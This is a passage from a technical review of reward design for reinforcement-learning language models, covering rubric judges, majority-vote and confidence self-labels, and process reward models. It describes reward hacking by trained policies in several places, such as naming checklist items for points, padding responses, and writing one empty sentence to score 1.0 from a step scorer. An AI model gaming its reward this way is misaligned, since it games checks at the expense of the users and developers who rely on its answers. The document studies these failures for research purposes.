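|---|---|
| Rephrase it without changing the meaning | About +1 |
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
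| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer could score more than six points higher after losing its most important advice and gaining one empty mention. The researchers chose edits whose effect on quality they already knew, so this test, unlike the other methods here, doesn't need a gold judge to decide which answer is better.

A judge can also be fine-tuned on responses it has wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that when one group did this, it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found responses that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

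### Knowing when to stop

If a policy improves at first and gets worse later, a developer can stop training when the policy is at its best. The developer can't identify that point from the training reward, because the reward keeps rising. Checking every saved model with a panel would identify it, but this is expensive and the result depends on the panel.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and compare how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

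$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is a response sampled with the rubric in the prompt. The average is per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ and the panel's reward peaked within 100 steps of each other and had a correlation of at least 0.91.

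The untrained model already did well when it could read the rubric, with a panel score of 0.75 in medicine. No trained policy did as well without seeing the rubric, so training may largely teach the policy to anticipate the criteria in rubrics. $\Delta$ can't detect a missing criterion, because a policy that writes perfectly to a bad rubric would still bring $\Delta$ close to zero.

### Dropping criteria at random

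A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all responses to the same question on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO can compare their rewards fairly.

On average, dropout only shrinks the signal by a constant factor, which GRPO's normalisation removes. But it also adds noise, mostly to responses whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. A lead from one criterion of weight 6 gets three times as much variance as an equal lead from three criteria of weight 2. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they present the explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

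They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on new benchmarks:

| Field | Best score, no dropout | Best score, 50% dropout | Average late score, no dropout | Average late score, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

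Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who stopped at the best step without dropout would have a better model than one who used dropout and kept training, so dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, and so was giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the gold score further at every model size.

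Yang and colleagues warn that their gold judge is not ground truth. They say a fixed bias in that judge would shift its whole curve, but could not make the curve fall while the training judge's score rose. Errors that change along with the policy could produce that pattern. They also ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Rules other than adding up points

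With a weighted average, a response can make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones. In the fever example, a response that omits the urgent-care advice but meets the other two criteria earns 0.5. The policy can easily earn such points by adding unrequested material.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only if the response meets every criterion in the group. If the first two criteria form a group with a weight of 8, the response without the urgent-care advice scores 0.2 instead of 0.5. However, the original response, which includes that advice but omits how to measure the temperature, also falls to 0.2. The grouping therefore has to reflect which requirements depend on each other. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as a delay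 in seeking urgent care.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's own detailed criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether a response makes the right decision for the user.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
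|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted average | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted average, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter responses barely helped, so length alone does not explain the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Using one overall score, as in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, worked about as well as the full method and is much simpler.

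These results partly support both explanations of the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Adding up points does cause some of the damage, because the criteria stayed the same while the outcome changed. But every reward-trained policy in the table remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness, so missing or misread criteria could also explain much of the damage. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, and its responses grew to more than three times their original length.

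Fine-tuning on stored responses from RubricHub avoided the loss and raised appropriateness to 66.3, but it lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1 to 36.0. For medical advice, imitating good responses worked better here than rewarding the policy's own responses.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not a clinician, judged both coverage and appropriateness. GPT-5.6-luna ranked the methods in nearly the same order, which makes the comparison in medicine more credible. However, the two judges sometimes disagreed sharply when they compared trained and untrained models without a rubric. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1.2%, so training could have looked like a clear failure or a clear success depending on which judge was used.

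They agreed about writing, where both preferred the model trained with the weighted average in nearly every pair. Its score on separate criteria also rose by 16.0 points. The paper does not settle why writing improved when medicine did not. Under the writing rubrics, naming a checklist item without developing it earned almost no credit, so the easiest shortcut in medicine did not work there.

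## Labels with no outside check

A judge has to read every rollout, and a stored answer requires someone who can work it out. A developer can avoid both requirements by having the policy label its own attempts, based on how well they agree with each other or how confident the policy was when it generated them. The developer can then train on any question, but nothing outside the model confirms the labels.

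### Voting on the answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses labels by majority vote. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every rollout that matches it gets a reward of 1.

Suppose we sample eight rollouts for the prime problem. Five include 1 as a prime and end with 78, two end with the correct answer, 77, and one ends with 75. The vote selects 78 as the label because it is the most common answer.

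| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 77 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 75 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote accepts five of the six wrong rollouts and rejects both correct ones, so $J$ on this problem is 1 − 5/6 − 1 = −0.83. Only the sixth wrong rollout, which answered 75, gets the right reward. Training on these rewards makes the common mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely.

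If the majority answer had been correct, all eight rewards would have been correct too. The method therefore depends on how often the policy's most common answer is correct.

### What voting gained

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the questions of the benchmark that will test it, without seeing the answers. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. These are scores before and after training:

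| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes worked almost as well as training it on the true answers.

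The trained model can also be more accurate than a vote among the untrained model's responses. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a vote over 1,024 responses from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single responses from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (They say the benchmark was AIME 2024, but their trained scores for two models equal the AMC scores in *TTRL*, so the benchmark name is probably a mistake.) This is possible because each training step takes a new vote among the current model's responses, so the labels can improve as the model does.

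### Wrong labels with right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. A reward can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, with two rollouts answering 78 and the other six each giving a different answer. The label is 78, so the two rollouts that gave it are wrongly rewarded. The other six correctly receive 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct.

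A wrong label leads to wrong rewards only for rollouts that match it and rollouts that are correct. On hard problems both groups are small, because the policy is rarely right and its wrong answers differ from one another. The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses. If 63% of the problems have wrong labels, and about 13% of the rollouts for each of those problems get the wrong reward, then about 8% of all rewards are wrong.

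The 92% accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds because this policy was right only about 13% of the time. A checker that rejected every answer would have been about 87% accurate and taught the policy nothing. The errors also fall on the rollouts that most affect training. In the scattered group, the two rollouts that gave the wrong answer, 78, each get an advantage of +1.73, and no correct rollout gets a positive advantage. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. Its method rewards an answer only under a strict consensus and separately marks unlikely answers as wrong.

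### Rewarding confidence

Another source of labels is the probability the policy gave to its own words. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response $y$ to a question $x$, and another averages their logarithms:

$$r_{\text{product}} = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

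Rewarding a response for the product or the average of its token probabilities relies on the assumption that a confident response is more likely to be correct, but a policy can raise either one without solving the problem. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token response and 0.00003 for a 100-token one. He et al. found that policies trained on the product learned to write very short responses. The average doesn't fall just because a response is longer, but a policy can raise it by repeating predictable text, and theirs did.

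A third version, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's predictions are from a uniform distribution over tokens. Like majority voting, it degraded more slowly.

### The probability of a stored answer

Some methods keep the reference answer but drop the checker. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. If the reference answer is "77" and the policy would write that 80% of the time after a given trace, the reward for that trace is 0.8. An exact-match checker would give the same reward on average, since it would return 1 for 80% of the answers sampled after that trace. Gupta and Joshi note that this equivalence holds only when there is a single correct answer.

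This approach needs no program to parse the answer, which helps outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite RLPR, which averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens. They report that, on general questions, the chance that a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one was about 0.90 for RLPR, 0.69 for a model-based checker and 0.61 for a rule.

Like an exact-match checker, this reward undervalues sound reasoning when the final answer is equivalent to the reference but written differently, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one study, adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly. A wrong reference does the same harm here as with a checker.

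### How training on votes collapses

He and colleagues, whose team includes Zuo, show why votes and confidence eventually stop helping. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training ran to completion on one round of votes, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The odds of the majority answer always rise. A real update covers only part of that distance, but the next vote then starts from a larger majority. As long as the winning answer stays the same and each update makes progress, $p$ approaches 1 whether or not the answer is correct. On four single problems, the majority answer's share grew from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% in 50 steps.

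This process, which the researchers call sharpening, mostly makes the policy's likely answers even more likely. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the probability of its initial answer.

The same model trained on votes over about 17,000 problems kept pace with training on true answers at first, and then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The timing depended on the settings:

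| Setting | When training collapsed |
|---|---|
| Very small update batches, so most updates use outdated votes | Within 20 steps |
| 32 rollouts per problem | Within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per problem | Within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer rollouts per problem | Not within one pass through the data |
| The most stable settings, in a longer run | At about 1,000 steps, or four passes |

Sampling more rollouts makes the vote more reliable, but it also made the collapse happen sooner. He et al. attribute this to clearer majorities, which push the model more strongly towards the majority answer. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

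Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Sharpening explains why a high initial share doesn't last. Wrong labels produce mostly correct rewards only while the policy's mistakes are scattered. As the policy settles on one answer per problem, fewer rollouts disagree with a wrong label, and once all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, every reward is wrong. GRPO then gives all of them an advantage of zero, so the policy gets no signal from that problem to correct its answer.

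These findings are consistent with the TTRL results because those came from small sets of questions. He et al. saw no collapse over 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but they saw consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose even when they trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority labels were wrong. They suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally, whereas a large one shifts its general behaviour. The evidence therefore supports voting more as a way to adapt a model to a few questions than as a replacement for labelled training data.

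Models also differ in how soon they collapse. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on true answers, so He and colleagues propose a short voting run as a low-compute way to choose a base model. Identifying the point of collapse requires the true answers, because they define it as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, although they say the method needs no true answers.

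### Problems lost behind a rising average

Suppose a policy solves each of five problems 60% of the time and each of five others 20% of the time, for an average of 40%. Its majority answer is right on the first five, but on the others it usually makes the same mistake. After sharpening, it always solves the first five and never solves the others. The average has risen to 50%, but the policy can no longer solve half of the problems. Before training, eight attempts at any one of those problems would have produced at least one correct answer 83% of the time.

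Such losses occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which, across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AMC problems that the initial majority solved but the trained model did not reliably solve, and attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority labels. To detect such losses, a developer needs the true answers to some problems and must compare results problem by problem, or at least check whether any of several attempts succeeds.

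### Buying back some outside checking

A developer who can't check every label can still check the most important ones. JURY-RL, which Gupta and Joshi describe, takes a vote among the policy's answers to each problem and then tries to prove the winning answer in Lean, so only one answer per problem needs a proof, however many rollouts there are. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this method matched training on true answers for three models. One of them scored 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with the true answers.

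This check accepts some wrong answers, as an earlier section noted, but its errors have a different source from the policy's, so it doesn't accept a wrong answer just because the policy often gives it.

Getting true answers for some of the problems can also prevent collapse. In another study in the survey, labeling 20% of the problems was enough when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. This is probably because a label changes nothing where the vote was already right, and random choice puts many of the labels on such problems.

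Even a poor outside check can help if its verdict is not final. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool-based checker whose accepted answers were correct only 25% to 39% of the time. Using it to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it to discard answers did harm. Methods that stabilise voting without any outside signal have only delayed collapse, because they cannot correct a mistake that most rollouts share.

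### Self-play still needs a check

In self-play, models create their own problems or training examples. Li and colleagues argue that this only moves the work of curation to whatever determines which examples are accepted. STaR, an early method, has a model write its own reasoning but uses known answers to select which reasoning to keep. Absolute Zero has a model invent programming tasks and uses a Python interpreter to establish the correct results.

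The interpreter provides an outside check, but only on what a program prints. Suppose a model writes a program to add up the primes below 20, and the program prints 78. That label is correct if the question is "What does this program print?" but wrong if the question is what the primes add up to, which is 77. Running the program doesn't establish which question was intended.

R-Zero has a weaker basis for its labels. One model writes problems, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The first model's reward is highest when the second is about 50% confident, so training keeps pushing it toward harder problems. Majority votes are least reliable on those problems, and Li and colleagues note that label accuracy can fall as the generated tasks get harder.

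He et al. tested a policy that judges its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, where the goal is to combine given numbers to reach a target. They class this as an external reward because checking a solution is easier than finding one. This reward worked much better than a confidence reward, and the true success rate kept rising. However, the policy was still judging itself, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two checking prompts. A few lines of code could check these puzzles without relying on the policy's judgment.

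### Random rewards that raised scores

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so $J$ is zero and the policy should only drift. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. There are three competing explanations for these results.

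The first is clipping, GRPO's cap on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Suppose the cap is a 20% relative change in either direction. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper cap at 1.2%. A token at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible, so the cap limits only its fall. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, this includes a code-like style of reasoning that often leads to correct answers.

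The second is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an unseen benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

The third explanation is the strength of the model. Proponents of this explanation calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and they also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

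Contamination best fits the pattern across benchmarks, but it doesn't explain how a random reward would bring out remembered answers. Clipping could explain that, so the first two explanations are compatible. The gains outside the Qwen family suggest that neither explanation is complete. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. A further experiment could train several model families with and without clipping, using problems written after all the starting models had been trained.

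### Control runs for a claimed gain

If random rewards can add 21 points, a higher score after training on votes doesn't show that the votes were informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend most of the controls below. Zuo and colleagues made the comparison with true answers, as did He and colleagues.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random rewards | Whether the score would have risen without informative labels |
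| Rewards for format only | Whether the policy has merely learned to finish and present its answer |
| Rewards from true answers | How much of the possible gain the labels achieve |
| A second model family | Whether the gain depends on how one family was pre-trained |
| Problems newer than the model | Whether the model is recalling answers it has seen |

The format control matters for TTRL because part of the gain may come from the model learning to stop and state its answer within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from about 2,340 tokens to 620.

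How much TTRL helps also depends on the model and task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated TTRL on three test sets and found gains of 0.3 to 28.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0 to 23.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The large gains came only where the model was already well suited to the task.

Zuo and colleagues tested several model families, and Llama's improvement on MATH-500 is harder to attribute to contamination. But their largest gains come from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and they mainly compare the trained model with the untrained one. That comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the votes and how much random rewards might also have produced.

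## Labels on individual reasoning steps

Suppose a policy solves the prime problem in ten steps. Step 1 correctly lists the eight primes below 20, and steps 2 to 8 add them up one at a time. At step 4 the policy writes 10 + 7 = 18. It makes no further mistake, but the running total stays one too high. Step 9 confirms that the list of primes is complete, and step 10 gives the answer as 78.

An outcome label marks the whole attempt as wrong, so GRPO penalises all ten steps equally if another rollout in the group succeeded. A step label marks step 4 as the error, so training can discourage the false sum without discouraging the correct list of primes.

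Outcome labels can also reward mistakes. If the policy writes 29 + 13 = 41 at step 6, this error cancels the first one, so the policy reaches the correct answer, 77, and training reinforces both false sums.

But step labels don't all measure the same thing. The table shows three possible labels for the attempt that ended in 78. For the last column, we assume a developer cut the solution off after each step and had the policy finish it eight times.

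| Step | Valid by itself? | All steps so far valid? | Continuations that reach 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: 5 + 5 = 10 | Yes | Yes | 7 of 8 |
| 4: 10 + 7 = 18 | No | No | 3 of 8 |
| 5: 18 + 11 = 29 | Yes | No | 2 of 8 |

The first two labels describe whether a step is valid, and the third estimates the chance of eventual success. A false step can still have a fair chance of success if the policy often corrects its mistakes, while a valid step can have a low chance if the rest of the problem is too hard.

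### Where step labels come from

People usually judge whether a step is valid, but their instructions determine what counts as valid. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. *VersaPRM* (2025) accepts a logical step that heads in the wrong direction, but rejects a step that takes extensive effort to verify. A logical but unproductive step could therefore be labeled a mistake in the first dataset and good in the second.

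Human labels are expensive and still contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically, using continuations like those in the table. Three of the eight continuations after step 4 reach the correct answer, 77, so the step's soft label is 3/8 = 0.375. With only eight samples, this label has a standard error of about 0.17. The hard label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded, so it marks the step as good even though the step's sum is wrong.

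Continuations also take a lot of computation. Generating eight continuations after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution produces 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 further steps, as much text as 36 complete solutions.

OmegaPRM reduces the computation by searching for the first error. Suppose no continuation recovers from the false sum. The search first tests the solution after step 5, where every continuation fails. It then tests after steps 2 and 3, where some succeed, and after step 4, where they all fail. That makes four tests instead of nine. But with the recoveries in the table, two continuations from step 5 would succeed, and the search would look for the error among the later steps. The method therefore works best with a policy that rarely corrects itself.

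A language model can also judge each step. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that judges have produced better step-label data than continuations. A judge's labels can still be wrong, though. In the PRO-Step audit, agreement on reasoning steps was barely above chance.

Alibaba's Qwen team combined the two methods in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The team kept a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This removes some of each method's mistakes. It probably also removes many solutions in which the policy can recover from an error, because the methods measure different things and should disagree on those solutions.

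Formal tools can supply labels too. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels measure validity if each formal step means the same as the written one.

### The first comparisons

Most developers use step labels to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of new solutions. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared such a model with one trained on outcome labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions.

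They sampled 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step (the trace error).

| Training of the policy | How they chose a solution | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, filtered by final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
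| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions, filtered by final answer | Outcome-label model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-label model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step-label model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from the outcome-label model | Outcome-label model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from the step-label model | Step-label model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

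The paper emphasises that policies trained only on final answers, without first imitating human solutions, had a trace error of at least 12.4%, while its best process-based method reached 3.8%. But these policies differ in more than their labels. In the last two rows, where both policies start by imitating human solutions, the outcome-label model did as well as the step-label model. The trace errors come from 200 problems per policy and depend heavily on whether an error counts when one rater objects or only when both do, so gaps of less than a point mean little.

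Uesato and colleagues also found that the outcome-label model's scores agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. This may be because a wrong step in an easy word problem seldom leads to the right answer, so checking the steps is a good way to predict the outcome. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to GSM8K. The step-label model also had an advantage in the comparison, because its training started from the outcome-label model's parameters.

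*Let's Verify Step by Step* reached a more favourable conclusion about step labels, using harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. The OpenAI researchers used reward models to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the model trained on outcome labels did so for 72.4%. The difference is 5.8 percentage points, or a relative improvement of about 8%, which is the figure given in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

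The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the labels. They used their best step-label model in place of human annotators and trained smaller models on the same solutions with either step or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels still performed better. Outcome labels from the step-label model also worked better than labels from a final-answer check, partly because the model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Some of the advantage of step labels may therefore come from removing these false positives, which a stricter outcome label could also do.

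This evidence comes from a fixed policy, so it supports using step labels to select among finished solutions. Like other checkers, a process reward model used as a reward would also have to stay reliable as the policy adapts to it.

### What outcome labels can reveal in theory

Outcome labels contain some information about individual steps. If solutions that begin by counting 1 as a prime fail far more often than others, a model can learn from outcome labels alone that this step is bad.

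Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their method looks for step rewards whose sum over each solution matches its outcome label as closely as possible, and then trains as if people had supplied those step rewards. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of the order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

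where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of labelled solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions the learner considers and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is large if the policy under evaluation often takes steps that are rare in the data.

The bound grows as a power of $H$, not exponentially, which is why Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can still require much more data. If solutions become twice as long and nothing else changes, a developer needs eight times as many of them to keep the same bound.

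Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to language models, and one is coverage. In a board game, many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so data on one game can help with another. For a language model, the state is usually the whole text written so far, so every different solution ends in a different state. $C$ can then be as large as the ratio between the probabilities of entire solutions, which may be very large. Process supervision needs coverage as well, so the comparison between the two still holds, but perhaps neither guarantee is useful in practice.

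The other assumption is that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards, which rules out cases where two arithmetic errors cancel out. If a developer wants valid reasoning but labels only the final answer, those labels will never penalise a mistake that doesn't change the answer, however much data there is. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states the same limit: under outcome supervision, any test of whether a step was correct must rely on how that step changes the distribution of outcomes.

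Jia and colleagues also examine labels that come from continuations. They prove that a step's advantage, meaning how much it changes the expected outcome, can serve as an optimal step reward, whereas the expected outcome after the step, which Math-Shepherd's soft label estimates, may not. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of success and restates the problem. The chance remains 60%, so the step's advantage is zero. If the reward were the chance itself, the step would receive 0.6, and if a developer adds up the step rewards, the policy can increase its total by restating the problem again.

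Theory cannot show whether step labels or outcome labels are the better choice, because that depends on the resources needed to produce them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares the two at a fixed number of examples. In its legal compliance assistant example, each training example needs 12 step labels under process supervision but only one verdict under outcome supervision. A practical comparison would instead fix the resources used. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer could use the computation needed to label one ten-step solution with continuations to generate 36 more solutions and check their answers with a rule.

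### The step credit already in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but rollouts in a group often begin with the same tokens. When they do, the updates to those shared tokens are added together.

In the group of eight from the start of this report, three rollouts correctly answered 77. Suppose those three and two wrong ones begin with the words "Start with 2". Each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.29, which raises the probability of that opening, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77, which lowers it. The average is +0.46. Suppose also that the two rollouts that counted 1 as a prime begin with "Start with 1". Both are wrong, so the average for their opening is −0.77. GRPO has in effect scored the two openings differently, although only the final answers were checked.

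In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to a method that scores each opening shared by several rollouts with the average reward of those rollouts. This average is the same kind of estimate as a Math-Shepherd label, with the group's own rollouts serving as the continuations. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group.

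In their training runs, 99.8% of groups of six rollouts contained some shared opening. That figure is a poor measure of how much credit GRPO assigns, because a group counts even if only two of its rollouts share just their first word. The fraction of tokens in shared openings rose sharply during training as the policy's rollouts became more alike. For long reasoning traces that diverge after a few words, most tokens would still get only the outcome of their own rollout.

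The implied score also measures the chance of success. If a flawed shortcut usually reaches the right answer, its shared opening receives positive credit. The theorem therefore gives developers who use GRPO reason to doubt that they also need Math-Shepherd labels, but it doesn't undermine the value of labels for whether a step is valid.

Sullivan and Koller use the result to find a weakness in GRPO. An opening shared by many rollouts gets a proportionally larger update, which can suppress a good solution that happens to start like several bad ones. They divide the update for each token by the number of rollouts that share it. They then trained two small models with and without this change and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

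| Model | Drift penalty | Untrained | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

The largest gain partly reflects a poor baseline, a GRPO run that had made the model worse. The other gains are modest, and some of the benchmarks are so small that a few problems can shift the average. Still, the change takes almost no extra computation and no step labels, so it is a useful comparison for any method that needs them.

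### When step scores become the reward

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave three reasons for leaving them out. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, whether an intermediate step is correct is hard to tell, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it in response takes more resources and complicates the pipeline.

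Training a process reward model on step labels has a drawback even if the labels are perfect. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that such a model is a learned verifier and so brings back the weaknesses that RLVR removed by checking answers with a program. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates outcome rewards as harder to hack than step scores, because a model can pad its solution with wordy but empty steps.

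In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show how quickly this can happen. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. They used two such models in separate runs.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first wrong step, so the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical mistake.

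Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, so its score after the last step served as the reward. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out how much of this second gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

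The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but this does not mean the reasoning improved, since accuracy had hardly changed. A policy can also learn to include the kinds of step that the scorer rates highly, however it words them. The 43% applies only to the Skywork model. The setup was also unusually hard, because a policy that solves almost no AIME problems produces few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce.

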